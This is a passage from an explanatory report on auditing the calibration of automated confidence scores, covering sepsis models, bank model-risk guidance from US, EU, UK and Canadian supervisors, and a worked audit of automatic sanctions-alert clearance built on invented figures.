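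Arrests, medical costs and antibiotic orders are weak outcome labels because each partly records what police, insurers or doctors chose to do. A model that learns to predict those choices can appear well calibrated while repeating their errors. Auditors can test for this by discarding every score produced after people had begun to act. When Dutta and colleagues kept only the scores from before the first order for a lactic acid test, which doctors use when they suspect sepsis, ranking ability under Sepsis-3 fell to 0.75. In the study by Wong and colleagues, a similar restriction lowered it by only 0.01 to 0.03. Auditors can also use a label that depends less on those choices, such as a blood test that every patient receives, or a review by experts who have not seen the score or the original decision.

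### Drift in deployed scores

A score that is well calibrated at launch can lose its calibration as the cases change, for example when a hospital starts treating different patients or a laboratory replaces a test. This gradual form of distribution shift is called drift. Dutta and colleagues calculated two measures of ranking ability for each week of their study, from March to August 2024, and found no drift.

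Neither measure could have revealed a loss of calibration. A hospital can detect that only by converting the scores into probabilities and comparing the number of cases they predict with the number that occur. Mass General Brigham had about 243 Sepsis-3 cases a week. With random variation alone, the weekly count would be within about 30 of its average in 19 weeks out of 20, so a check on weekly totals would usually miss a change in the overall rate of less than 12%. Adding up the differences between predicted and actual cases over many weeks can reveal smaller changes, but it takes longer to raise an alarm.

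A check on totals also cannot detect errors that cancel out between high and low scores, so the hospital should separately check scores near its threshold. The delay is much longer for loans, because a lender that defines default over one year must wait a year to check this month's scores. In the meantime, it can watch for changes in the mix of applicants, which may be an early warning but do not show whether calibration has changed.

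Old versions also cause problems. According to figures Epic gave Wong and colleagues, more than 100 organisations were still using its first sepsis model in August 2025, almost three years after its replacement became available.

### Where field results and laboratory results disagree

In the laboratory, Ovadia and colleagues found that calibration deteriorated quickly when they distorted images. The sepsis model still ranked patients well at Mass General Brigham more than nine months after its training data ended. Both findings can be true, because a few ordinary months change a hospital's patients far less than heavy blurring changes a photograph, and because a model can keep ranking well after its calibration worsens. The laboratory figures are therefore a poor guide to how fast a deployed score will decay, and the hospital figures give little indication of what would happen after a sudden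 change such as an epidemic.

Miscalibration looks easier to repair on benchmarks than in deployed systems. On benchmark images, temperature scaling often removes most of the error by adjusting a single parameter. Mass General Brigham has thousands of labelled sepsis cases, more than enough to fit a similar correction. But scores corrected to match the Sepsis-3 definition exactly would predict 5,832 cases in the study period, and there were only 2,366 under the SEP-1 definition. The corrected scores would overstate the risk of SEP-1 sepsis by a factor of about 2.5, and no recalibration method can determine which definition the hospital's alarm should predict.

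## What supervisors ask of models and their validators

The outside tests of COMPAS and the sepsis model depended on people choosing to do them, but bank supervisors can ask for such tests as part of their job. In their documents, supervisors usually ask banks to compare predictions with outcomes, but they rarely specify a measure of calibration or what result counts as failure. The ECB is unusual in prescribing even the formula for its test of default probabilities, the Jeffreys test.

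### The April 2026 guidance in the United States

Three federal agencies supervise US banks: the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. On 17 April 2026 they issued joint guidance on models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2, 2026) replaces guidance from 2011 and a 2021 statement on models used against money laundering. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (Bulletin 2026-13, 2026) also withdraws a handbook booklet and a 1997 bulletin on examining credit-scoring models.

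The agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. They exclude simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no such theory behind them. The payment bank's clearance model would count, but a rule that clears everyone whose date of birth conflicts with the list probably would not, even if it made more mistakes than the model.

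Banks should check a model more rigorously when more depends on it. The agencies judge how much depends on a model by its exposure, meaning how much business its output affects, and by its purpose. They generally treat models that help a bank meet regulatory requirements as riskier than others. They also warn that an accurate model can be high-risk if a bank misuses it, for instance by treating a prediction of analysts' decisions as the probability of a true match.

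### What a validation covers

The agencies divide validation into three parts. The first, conceptual soundness, concerns the model's design, including its assumptions, the data its developers selected and the tests they ran. The agencies accept that for some models, measuring interpretability or comparing the model with others may be more practical than examining the theory. At this stage, a validator of the payment model would ask what its score of 0.99 is supposed to predict and whether the developers had enough Turkish spellings in their data.

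A calibration test belongs under what supervisors call outcomes analysis, which compares a model's outputs with what actually happened. If the errors are large, or persistently outside the bank's own performance limits, the bank may need to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model. The guidance mentions recalibration only as a remedy, and does not name a calibration measure or specify how many cases a bank should test.

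Two banks could therefore follow the guidance and reach opposite conclusions about the same model. Suppose both use the model that judged the 10,000 alerts in the earlier example. Its ECE was 0.033, and it made 150 wrong clearances at a confidence of 0.99, where 50 were expected. The first bank limits ECE to 0.05, so the model passes. The second allows wrong clearances to exceed the expected number by at most half, so its limit is 75 and the model fails.

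Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still works as products, customers, data and markets change. The bank decides how often to report the results, depending on the model and how quickly new data arrives. For a clearance model, a sensible bank would also check the scores whenever the supplier releases a new version.

Validation normally comes before first use. If a bank urgently needs a model sooner, the agencies suggest limiting its use or watching it more closely. For instance, the payment bank could send every alert to an analyst until it had enough outcome labels to justify an auto-clear threshold.

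The agencies want validation to include "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by people with the expertise to find faults, enough independence to be objective and enough standing to get changes made. A validator who shows that a confidence score of 0.99 should be 0.97 achieves little if the payments department can ignore the finding. Management Solutions' *Revised Guide on Model Risk Management*, a consultancy's comparison of the new guidance with the 2011 text, notes that the new version puts more weight on the quality of the review than on strict organisational independence.

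### Models from vendors

Many banks buy their screening models from vendors, who may keep the code, data and method secret. The agencies apply the same principles to these models. They describe sound practice as learning how the vendor designed the model, what data it used and how well the model performs, then monitoring the model and comparing its outputs with outcomes. A bank that customises a vendor's model should document and justify its changes. For the payment model, those changes would include any recalibration of the vendor's scores.

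A vendor's secrecy hinders some of the three parts of validation more than others. A bank can test calibration without the vendor's help, because it already has the scores and can have a sample of clearances reviewed. Conceptual soundness is harder to assess, because the bank may have to accept the vendor's description of the training data. The agencies do not tell a bank what to do if the vendor refuses to provide one.

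### How much force the US guidance has

The guidance "does not set forth enforceable standards or prescriptive requirements", and the agencies promise not to criticise a bank for failing to follow it. According to a footnote, however, supervisors may still act if poor management of model risk results in violations of law or unsafe or unsound practices.

A bank that never tested its confidence scores would thus not face criticism merely for departing from the guidance. If the scores led it to pay sanctioned people, it could face action for breaking the law. If there were no known harm, an examiner who wanted to criticize the bank would have to argue that the lack of testing was itself unsafe.

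The agencies consider the guidance most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, although a smaller bank with many complex models may also need it. The OCC had already said in 2025 that its guidance does not require small community banks to validate their models every year.

### Generative and agentic systems

The guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions on its own. The agencies consider both too new and fast-changing to cover, and leave each bank to choose suitable controls. The guidance therefore covers a logistic regression that clears sanctions alerts, but not the language models that Huyut tested on the same job.

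In April the agencies said they planned to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including these systems, "in the near future". On 4 November 2026 the OCC published *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its own examiners. The title comes from an executive order that President Trump signed on 29 September to replace the term "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The Federal Register published the order on 2 October. The OCC uses the new term for the technologies previously called AI, together with their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities", so the term does not imply that a bank's system is smarter than its staff.

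The OCC's framework is meant for examiners, who should not treat AI as a separate category of risk. It imposes no duties on banks, and Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC doesn't expect banks to use it to assess themselves. The law firm Morrison Foerster nevertheless sees it as a guide to what examiners may consider (*OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence*, 2026).

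Its main principle is that controls could increase with the harm a failure would cause, however sophisticated the system is. For example, the OCC says a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff write drafts. This principle suits clearance better than the definition in the April guidance, under which fixed rules may receive no attention at all. A system that releases payments would deserve closer examination than one that writes notes for an analyst, even if both used the same language model.

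### Monitoring, testing and auditability in the OCC framework

The framework has sixteen components, and several relate to confidence scores. Morrison Foerster reports that the measures and limits a bank uses to monitor performance may depend on the possible consequences, the system's autonomy and how quickly it changes. Monitoring may cover average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm.

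An average can miss a rare event entirely. System B in the earlier example had an ECE of zero but cleared the listed person along with everyone else.

The range, rigour, frequency and independence of testing may likewise depend on the stakes. The OCC lists testing, documentation and auditability, vendor risk, and internal audit under "assurance", which it describes as evidence that controls continue to work. For a confidence score, that evidence would have to include the four records a calibration test needs: the score, decision, outcome label and model version.

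The framework also distinguishes two kinds of human control. A human in the loop approves an output before the bank acts on it, while a human on the loop watches the system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. Payments above the auto-clear threshold have no human in the loop, by design. Someone who watched 5,000 automatic clearances in an eight-hour day would have less than six seconds for each, so a bank that relied on this person to catch wrong clearances would have trouble showing that they had the practical ability to intervene.

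Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that the umbrella group for state agencies has published questions, documents and risk tiers for examiners. States supervise about 79% of US banks, most of which are small.

### The ECB's guide to internal models

A bank in the euro area needs the ECB's permission to calculate its capital requirements with its own models. The ECB explains in a guide how it intends to judge those models. The guide adds nothing to EU law, and where it recommends a "best practice", a bank may comply in another way. The guide still carries more weight than the US guidance because the ECB decides whether a bank may use the model. The guide does not cover clearance models, although the ECB expects banks to manage the risks of all the models they use.

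Every model in the guide's scope needs validation before its first use and every year after that. The ECB accepts three ways of separating validators from developers: two units under different senior managers, two units under the same senior manager, or separate staff in one unit. It expects large and complex banks to use the first. The US agencies attach little importance to how the bank organises its validators as long as the review is rigorous.

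The ECB also sets expectations for outcome labels. If people use judgement to decide whether a borrower is in default, the bank needs clear guidelines and should regularly check that different people do not label cases in systematically different ways. The same check would be valuable for clearances. Suppose two reviewers each examine 500 clearances drawn at random from the same pool, and one finds five errors while the other finds 20. The difference is about three standard errors, so the reviewers are probably applying different standards. The measured error rate would be 1% or 4%, depending on whose labels the auditor used.

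### Machine learning in the ECB guide

The ECB has a separate section on machine learning, which it defines as models with many parameters or highly non-linear formulas that are hard to explain, so ordinary logistic regression is excluded. Validators should pay particular attention to how these models perform on cases outside the training data and from other periods.

One footnote describes an easily overlooked source of miscalibration. Banks often use the same past borrowers to train a ranking method and to calculate the default rate in each grade. A flexible method partly memorises its training cases, so it sorts known defaulters into the risky grades more accurately than it will sort new ones. The calculated default probabilities are then too low for the safest grades and too high for the riskiest. In a clearance model, the same mistake would make the highest confidence scores too high.

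Some models keep changing after launch. The ECB wants banks to monitor how each update alters the outputs, to stop major changes from taking effect automatically, and to notice when a series of small changes adds up to a major one. For example, five updates might each add 0.2 percentage points to the error rate at a confidence of 0.99. Each could look too small to report, but together they would double the error rate from 1% to 2%.

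An outsider should also be able to reproduce a model. The ECB expects banks to keep the random seeds used in training and, for some methods, the exact order of the training cases, because both can change the result. It considers systems that can replicate and verify individual decisions best practice. With such a system, an auditor could confirm that a logged score came from the approved version of the model.

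When a model's logic is not immediately plausible, the ECB expects the bank to use explanation tools that measure how much each input contributes, both overall and to a single prediction. It wants validators to examine these tools at least once a year and banks to document the tools' weaknesses, a sensible precaution because LIME, SHAP and other methods often disagree. The ECB also expects validators to use the tools to find out why estimates differ from outcomes.

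A bank has to justify a model's complexity by the gain in performance. If a short decision tree did almost as well as a neural network on new cases, the ECB's approach would favour the tree.

The June 2026 edition of the guide only removed material on one credit-risk estimate, so the machine-learning section that banks use is unchanged.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is binding law and applies beyond banking. It classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, but exempts those that detect financial fraud. A high-risk system must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and its provider must state that level and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use.

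Accuracy in this sense need not include calibration. A provider could truthfully report that 95% of its system's decisions are right and give no evidence about the scores between 0.90 and 0.99. European standards bodies are drafting technical standards that make the Act's duties more specific. A provider that follows a finished standard will be presumed to comply, so the choice of measures in those standards may matter more in practice than the wording of the Act.

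The Act also requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. Whoever holds the logs must generally keep them for at least six months, and financial institutions keep them with the records that banking law requires. Six months would be too short to test the calibration of one-year default probabilities, so a lender needs to keep its scores longer than that.

Providers must also design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, override it and remain aware of automation bias. A lender would have stronger evidence of oversight if it measured how often its staff corrected wrong decisions.

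For credit scoring, the provider assesses its own compliance before putting the system on the market. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act's high-risk duties were originally due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, and the Parliament and member states both backed 2 December 2027 as the new date for uses such as credit scoring.

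The Act may affect capital models indirectly, because banks must also use the ratings behind their capital calculations in actual lending decisions. The ECB notes that the Act could affect ECB supervision through this link.

### What the EU's court requires companies to explain

The EU's data protection law gives people rights against decisions made solely by automated means, including a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted these rights in two cases about credit scores.

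The first concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency, which argued that it only produced scores and lenders made the decisions. In December 2023 the court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. Scoring companies therefore cannot avoid the rules by leaving the final decision to their customers.

In the second case, a mobile phone company in Austria refused a woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court ruled in February 2025 that she was entitled to learn which of her data Dun & Bradstreet had used and how, in terms she could understand. A complicated formula would not be enough, but the company could tell her how different data would have changed the result, a counterfactual explanation of the kind Wachter and colleagues proposed. If Dun & Bradstreet considers the information a trade secret,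 it must give it to the authority or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

The AI Act adds a right to an explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. These rights help people find errors in their own data, but they do not entitle anyone to learn how often the score is correct.

### The United Kingdom and Canada

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published *AI in financial services* (2026) in October and updated it on 1 December. It gives examples of good practice and areas for improvement, drawn from the FCA's supervision, its contact with industry and its AI Lab, which includes a live-testing programme. Examples can show firms what a supervisor approves of without setting a test that every firm must pass.

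Canada's banking supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, has a new guideline on model risk, E-23, that takes effect on 1 May 2027. It covers federally regulated institutions, including insurers, and its definition of a model includes AI and machine-learning methods. Institutions must rate each model's risk and match the depth of review and monitoring to the rating. Like the US agencies, the Canadian supervisor sets principles and leaves the choice of statistical measures to the institution.

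| Document | What it asks for on scores | Who checks | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| US guidance, April 2026 | Comparison with outcomes, within the bank's own limits | Internal or outside validators | Not enforceable by itself |
| OCC framework, November 2026 | Possible attention to average results and rare failures | OCC examiners | No duties for banks |
| ECB guide, June 2026 | Yearly validation, with tests on new cases | Independent validators, internal audit, ECB | Explains binding law; the ECB can refuse permission |
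| EU AI Act | A stated level of accuracy | The provider, for credit scoring | Binding, with fines |
| EU court rulings | Reasons for a decision | Data protection authorities and courts | Binding |
| FCA examples, October 2026 | Illustrations of good practice | The firm | Illustrative |
| Canadian guideline, 2027 | Review and monitoring matched to risk | The institution | Supervisory expectation |

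### Flexible principles or fixed tests

Supporters of flexible principles argue that no single test suits every bank. The US agencies believe a practice that works at one bank may be ineffective at another. When they issued the April guidance, the OCC (2026) described it as part of an effort to reduce unnecessary burden and base examinations on risk.

There are good statistical arguments against mandatory calibration measures. A significance test can flag a trivial calibration gap in a very large group and miss a serious one in a small group, and a supplier could meet a limit on expected calibration error (ECE) by giving every case the same score. Suppliers would also have a reason to improve any mandatory measure even if their decisions don't improve.

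Critics reply that vague principles leave banks guessing. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article, points out that examiners will still ask how a bank tests and monitors its generative and agentic systems. Banks therefore need an answer, although SR 26-2 lets them choose it. The article also cites Enron's risk committee and WorldCom's internal audit as evidence that companies can have controls on paper without using them to challenge anyone.

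Another argument for fixed tests is that a bank could otherwise choose a measure and limit that its model will pass. Banks that use different measures also can't be compared. Casellina and colleagues could examine 45 EU banks together only because the banks' figures on predicted and actual defaults were comparable.

The two positions are closer than they seem, because a supervisor can standardise the measurement without setting a pass mark. The ECB already does this with the Jeffreys test. For clearances, a supervisor could ask each bank how many cases it cleared in each score range, how many of those it reviewed at random, and how many of the reviewed clearances were wrong. The bank would set its tolerance in advance, according to the harm a wrong clearance could do.

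Such a scheme would still depend on the quality of the reviews. Suppose two banks each have 100 wrong clearances in their samples. The first bank's reviewers recognise 95 of them, and the second's recognise 60. The second bank would report the lower error rate and look safer. Before comparing the two, the supervisor would need to test both sets of reviewers on the same known true matches.

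## A worked audit of automated compliance clearance

Supervisors mostly leave the choice of calibration test to the bank. A bank that clears compliance alerts automatically has to choose carefully, because errors are rare and nobody is likely to report them. Rules on sanctions and money laundering legally require testing but give little guidance on how to test a confidence score.

### Two kinds of alert

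Sanctions screening usually happens before a payment leaves the bank, whereas money-laundering monitoring searches completed transactions for suspicious patterns. The US Department of Justice's *Statement Of Facts*, which TD Bank accepted in its plea agreement, describes how this monitoring usually works. Software checks transactions against rules called scenarios and raises an alert when a transaction meets a rule's limits. An analyst closes the alert or sends it on for investigation. The bank may then file a suspicious activity report with the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN).

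Most alerts of both kinds are false because the events they are meant to catch are rare. Suppose a bank handles a million payments, ten of them to listed people. A name search that finds nine of the ten and wrongly flags 0.5% of the other payments raises nine true alerts and about 5,000 false ones. Banks accept this because missing a match costs far more than reviewing an alert. *Under AMLA, 95% false positives become a regulator's problem* (Irwin, 2026) puts the industry's usual share of false alerts at 95%, but Irwin works for Shufti, a screening vendor.

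The two kinds of alert need different outcome labels. A sanctions alert has a factual answer, but after a money-laundering alert, a bank seldom learns whether the customer committed a crime, so the label usually records only whether an investigator found the activity suspicious.

### What the law requires banks to test

Part 504, a rule from New York's financial regulator, requires a bank to test its sanctions filter from end to end before and after introducing it, according to the text on Justia. Where relevant, the tests must cover the matching logic, model validation, and the filter's input data and results. The bank must also keep checking whether its threshold settings suit its risks, and identify every data source that holds relevant data. It needs written procedures for investigating money-laundering alerts and deciding what to do about them. Banks must certify that they comply (WilmerHale,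 2016). A calibration test would fit under model validation, but Part 504 sets no measure, tolerance or sample size.

Federal law requires every bank's anti-money-laundering programme to include an independent audit function to test it, and that testing must be adequate. When the OCC (2024) penalised TD Bank, it listed independent testing among the bank's deficiencies.

The European Union's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) works under a regulation that applies from 10 July 2027, according to Nonnemann's *How the EU's new AML regulation will change personal data processing*. In June 2026, AMLA proposed guidelines on monitoring customers and their transactions. Its *Consultation on the draft Guidelines on ongoing monitoring of a business relationship* (2026) states that the principles apply to both financial and non-financial firms.

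The draft would let a firm close alerts automatically only if automated analysis finds no sign of suspicious activity or other material risk, according to CMS's *AMLA publishes draft guidelines on ongoing monitoring under Article 26(5) AMLR*. This condition is circular if the same model does the analysis. A model that misreads a Turkish spelling finds nothing wrong, so the alert qualifies for automatic closing. The draft's testing provisions are more useful to an auditor. Under these, firms should test their monitoring regularly and validate material changes, and using advanced technology doesn't count as proof that monitoring works. A firm could show that its monitoring works by reviewing a sample of the alerts it closed. AMLA published the final guidelines on 2 December 2026, according to Abbott Pugh's *AMLA wants firms to notice when ownership changes* (2026), so firms should take the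 exact conditions from that version.

Privacy First (2026), a Dutch campaign group, objected to the draft's whole approach to automation. It argued that nobody has shown these systems to be effective at detecting crime, that the draft never requires human intervention to be meaningful, and that secrecy prevents independent scrutiny. It wanted AMLA to treat such systems as prohibited for now. An audit of cleared and escalated alerts can answer the first objection for one bank, but it does not help a customer contest a decision, which is why Privacy First also asked for a right to challenge and an independent ombudsman.

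### Transactions that never receive a score

TD Bank's case shows how little a calibration test can reveal about a system with gaps in its coverage. According to the Department of Justice, between January 2018 and April 2024 the bank's automated monitoring left out 92% of its transactions by number (more than 14.6 billion) and 74% by value (over $18.3 trillion). The bank did not monitor domestic electronic transfers through the clearing house, most cheques, or transfers between its own accounts. Even if every alert had carried a perfectly calibrated score, the scores would have contained no information about the omitted transactions.

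Some transactions passed through the system but had almost no chance of raising an alert. In 2020 the bank added Zelle, a service for payments between individuals, to two existing scenarios. These scenarios flagged personal customers only for deposits above $10,000 or transfers above $9,000 within five days, but the bank limited personal Zelle activity to $10,000 over 30 days.

TD Bank also largely stopped checking for alerts it was missing. To test a scenario's threshold, analysts examine transactions just below it and count how many should have been reported. A senior executive told the bank's oversight committee that the bank did this for every scenario, but from 2018 to 2022 it did so for only one of about 40. For transactions involving high-risk countries, executives approved threshold changes only if they reduced false alerts or had no effect. This approach cuts costs, but counting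 only false alerts doesn't show how many true ones the bank loses.

Three money-laundering networks moved more than $670 million through TD Bank. FinCEN found that the bank had failed to report thousands of suspicious transactions worth about $1.5 billion. According to ABA Banking Journal (2024), the bank agreed to a criminal penalty of $1.43 billion, a forfeiture of $452.4 million and a civil penalty of $1.3 billion. It also agreed to several years under independent monitors.

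An auditor should begin by comparing the number of transactions in the bank's ledger with the number in the screening log, separately for each type of payment. They should also enter altered names of listed people at the start of the process and count how many raise an alert.

### Evidence on clearing alerts with AI

In *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?* (2025), Federal Reserve economists Allen and Hatfield compared language models with ordinary name-matching software. They took 260 organisation names and 429 addresses from US sanctions lists and paired each with four alternatives: an identical copy, a harmless variant, a similar but different entry, and an unrelated one. Four large models and four small ones rated how likely each of the 2,756 pairs was to match, on a scale from 0 to 100. Compared with the best matching software, the large models produced 92%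 fewer false matches and found 11% more true ones. The small models produced 80% fewer false matches.

Several features of the study limit what a bank can conclude from it. Half the pairs were true matches, whereas hardly any real alerts are. The study left out individuals' names because variations in spelling between alphabets were beyond its scope, but those variations caused many of the misses in Huyut's test. The economists say they did not try to reproduce a production system.

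The models' ratings also clustered near 0 and 100, so moving the threshold between 80 and 95 hardly changed the results. This clustering is convenient for separating matches from non-matches, but it doesn't show that the ratings are calibrated. A whole-number scale from 0 to 100 is too coarse for automatic clearance at a confidence of 0.999, because its smallest step corresponds to 0.01.

The large models took almost half a second per pair, more than 10,000 times as long as the matching software. Allen and Hatfield therefore propose a cascade. Identical strings and pairs that the software rates above 98 get a score of 100, pairs it rates below 45 get 0, and the rest go to a language model. This cut the running time by 45% without losing accuracy. Because a 0 can come from either the software or the language model, an auditor should sample and test the two groups separately.

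A second model can catch some of the first model's errors. OpenSanctions' *How LLMs are changing screening* (2026) describes using two language models to decide whether entries on different watchlists refer to the same person or company. One proposes a decision, the other checks for reasons it might be wrong, and a person handles disagreements. How much this helps depends on how often both models make the same mistake. If each wrongly separates 2% of true matches and their errors are independent, both would miss 0.04% of true matches. If half of each model's errors were shared, both would miss 1%, or 25 times as many.

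Vendors' publications contain more advice than measurement. AML Watcher, a screening vendor, recommends automatically clearing alerts with a low match score, provided the system records a reason. It cites Allen and Hatfield as confirming that language models do better "at high volumes", though they did not test this. Chartis Research's *The third era of alert adjudication*, written with the vendor Silent Eight, warns that averaging feature scores can hide a strong signal. For example, an alert might score 1.0 for an identical passport number and 0.1 for each of three other features. The average is about 0.33, so a system that discards alerts below 0.4 would discard a nearly certain match.

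### The invented system and its threshold

The bank and all figures in this audit are invented. The bank's model assigns each sanctions alert a probability that the match is false. In one quarter, the bank had 10,000 alerts, each about a different customer. The model cleared 8,000 and sent the other 2,000 to analysts, who found 36 true matches.

The bank derived its auto-clear threshold from costs. If the probability of a false match is p, clearing an alert has an expected cost of (1 − p) × M, where M is the cost of a missed match. Reviewing it costs R. Clearing is cheaper when

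(1 − p) × M < R, so p > 1 − R/M

The bank puts a review at $20 and a missed match at $20,000, so the threshold is 1 − 20/20,000 = 0.999.

| Cost of a missed match | Threshold with $20 reviews |
|---|---|
| $2,000 | 0.99 |
| $20,000 | 0.999 |
| $200,000 | 0.9999 |
| $2,000,000 | 0.99999 |

The review cost should include the harm of delaying an innocent customer's payment. If that adds $5, the threshold falls to 0.99875. The formula also assumes that a review always finds the match. If it finds only 80%, reviewing is worth less, and this change on its own also lowers the threshold to 0.99875.

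The cost of a missed match is much harder to estimate, because a missed match may have no consequences or may lead to a large penalty. If a missed match costs $2 million, the bank would need about 300,000 error-free reviews to show, by the rule of three, that its clearances met the threshold. With a cost that high and so few alerts, a bank has no practical way to justify automatic clearance from outcomes. A threshold based on cost also gives the bank no legal protection, since US authorities can penalise a bank for a prohibited payment it made by mistake.

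A small calibration error can make clearing an alert the wrong decision. At a score of 0.9992, the expected loss from clearing an alert appears to be $16, less than the $20 cost of a review. If the true probability is 0.994, the expected loss is $120.

### Preparing the records

The auditor first defines the decision as clearing the alert without human review, and labels it wrong if the customer was the person on the sanctions list in force when the alert was cleared. A person added to the list a week later does not count, because the name was not yet there to match. Reviewers may use documents that arrived after the decision, since the label should record who the customer really is.

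The auditor then holds constant everything that could change a score: the model version, the name-search settings, the daily copies of the sanctions lists and, for a language model, the exact prompt. The auditor analyzes alerts scored by another version separately. The log must record scores to at least four decimal places.

At this stage the auditor also sets the main test and the tolerance. The main test is whether the 8,000 clearances contain more missed matches than their scores imply. The tolerance is an error rate of 0.1%, which follows from the threshold. The auditor names one subgroup in advance, people whose names come from another alphabet, because earlier tests of name matching give good reason to expect errors with these names.

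### Sampling and reviewing the alerts

The auditor divides the clearances by score and samples each group separately, because a simple random sample would contain few alerts near the threshold, where errors are most likely.

| Scores | Alerts cleared | Mean confidence | Missed matches implied | Alerts reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9995 and above | 7,000 | 0.9998 | 1.4 | 1,500 |
| 0.999 to 0.9995 | 1,000 | 0.9992 | 0.8 | 500 |

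The auditor adds 400 of the alerts that went to analysts: the 36 true matches and 364 that the analysts cleared. Reviewing these shows whether the analysts' decisions were right. Including them also keeps reviewers from guessing what the system decided, which would be easy if it had cleared every file they saw. The auditor also plants 50 difficult, known true matches to measure how many the reviewers catch.

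Two reviewers judge every case independently, without seeing the score, the system's explanation, the original decision or each other's answer. Each chooses "same person", "different person" or "cannot tell", and a third expert settles disagreements. A high rate of agreement does not prove that the reviews are good because, with matches this rare, two reviewers who marked every alert "different person" without reading it would agree every time.

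Reviewing 2,450 cases twice, at $20 a review, costs $98,000. Automatic clearance saves about $160,000 a quarter, so the bank might do a full audit once a year and review smaller samples in between.

### Estimating the missed matches

The reviewers find one missed match among the 1,500 alerts in the 0.9998 group and three among the 500 in the 0.9992 group. Each reviewed alert in the first group stands for 7,000/1,500 = 4.67 alerts, and each in the second stands for two. The estimated total is

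1 × 4.67 + 3 × 2 = 10.7 missed matches

The scores imply 1.4 + 0.8 = 2.2. (Multiplying the overall rate of 4 in 2,000 by 8,000 would give 16, which is too high because the auditor deliberately oversampled the riskier group.)

To test whether chance could explain the difference, the auditor calculates how many errors the scores imply in the sample itself. This is 1,500 × 0.0002 + 500 × 0.0008 = 0.7. Counts of rare, independent events closely follow a Poisson distribution, so the chance of finding four or more is

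1 − e^(−0.7) × (1 + 0.7 + 0.7²/2 + 0.7³/6) ≈ 0.006

A calibrated model would produce a result like this about once in 170 audits. The evidence that the model is overconfident is therefore strong.

The size of the problem is much less certain. Four errors are about 5.7 times as many as expected, but the 95% interval for that ratio runs from 1.6 to 15. The estimated total of 10.7 errors has an interval from about 2.5 to 33, calculated with a method designed for weighted sums of rare events. The reviewers have already found four errors, so the true total for this quarter is at least four.

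Testing the groups separately gives a more useful result. In the 0.9992 group, the observed error rate is 0.6%, with a 95% interval from 0.12% to 1.7%. The whole interval is above the 0.1% tolerance, so these alerts should not be cleared automatically. In the 0.9998 group, the observed rate is 0.07%, which is within the tolerance, but the true rate could be as high as 0.3%, so the audit does not establish whether these clearances are safe.

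The auditor can also estimate what share of listed people the bank stops. If the analysts found every true match that reached them, the process stopped 36 of an estimated 46.7 matches, or 77%, whereas the scores implied 94%. Roughly a quarter of the listed people who raised an alert got through, even though about 99.9% of the clearances were correct. If the name search raises alerts for only 95% of listed people, the bank stops about 73% of them overall.

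### How reviewer mistakes could change the result

The whole finding rests on four labels. If an expert overturns some of them, the conclusion may change.

| Errors in the 0.9998 group | Errors in the 0.9992 group | Estimated missed matches | Chance of at least this many errors if calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 12.7 | 0.0008 |
| 1 | 3 | 10.7 | 0.006 |
| 1 | 2 | 8.7 | 0.03 |
| 0 | 3 | 6.0 | 0.03 |
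| 1 | 1 | 6.7 | 0.16 |

Overturning one label weakens the evidence, and overturning two removes most of it. If reviewers wrongly label only one innocent customer in 1,000 as a match, they will add about two apparent model errors in 2,000 reviews. A calibrated model would then appear to have made four or more errors 29% of the time.

Reviewers can also miss true matches. In this audit they catch 45 of the 50 planted ones, or 90%, so dividing the estimate by 0.9 raises it from 10.7 to 11.9. If the planted matches were easier to recognise than the matches the model clears, reviewers catch fewer than 90% of the latter and the corrected estimate is still too low.

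The auditor should obtain passports or other firm evidence for the four apparent errors. Checking only those four can only lower the estimate, because it can remove cases wrongly counted as errors but cannot find missed matches. The auditor should therefore also have an expert recheck a random selection of the alerts labelled "different person". Guidance from the Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates (CBUAE) asks for something similar in routine work, saying that a quality assurance process should check the accuracy and detail of screening reviews.

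Undecided cases need their own line in the results. If reviewers cannot identify two customers in the 0.9998 group, and both are in fact listed, the estimate rises by 9.3, to 20. Leaving such cases out assumes they are no riskier than the rest, but the model may have got them wrong because identifying information was missing.

### Checking subgroups and replaying decisions

Suppose a tenth of the alerts in each score group, 800 in all, involve names from another alphabet. The reviewers saw 200 of these alerts, and those 200 include three of the four errors, including the one in the 0.9998 group. If errors occurred at random, the probability that three or more of the four would be in this tenth would be 0.004. The auditor named the subgroup beforehand, so this probability needs no Bonferroni correction.

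The estimate for this subgroup is 8.7 missed matches in 800 alerts, compared with two in the other 7,200. Sending all 800 to analysts would cost $16,000 a quarter, and missing 8.7 matches costs about $173,000.

Replaying old decisions helps to find the cause. The auditor runs each logged alert through the same model version with that day's sanctions list. If a score doesn't match the log, the records or the version are wrong, and the auditor has to resolve this before relying on any other result. The auditor then changes one fact at a time. Suppose one of the wrongly cleared names scored 0.9993. If the score drops to 0.62 when the auditor enters the name in the spelling used on the list, and changing the nationality has no effect, the spelling is the likely cause.

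The auditor can also replay the whole quarter under proposed rules. If the threshold had been 0.9995 and analysts had seen every name from another alphabet, the bank would have reviewed 1,700 more alerts at a cost of $34,000. It would still have cleared 6,300 automatically.

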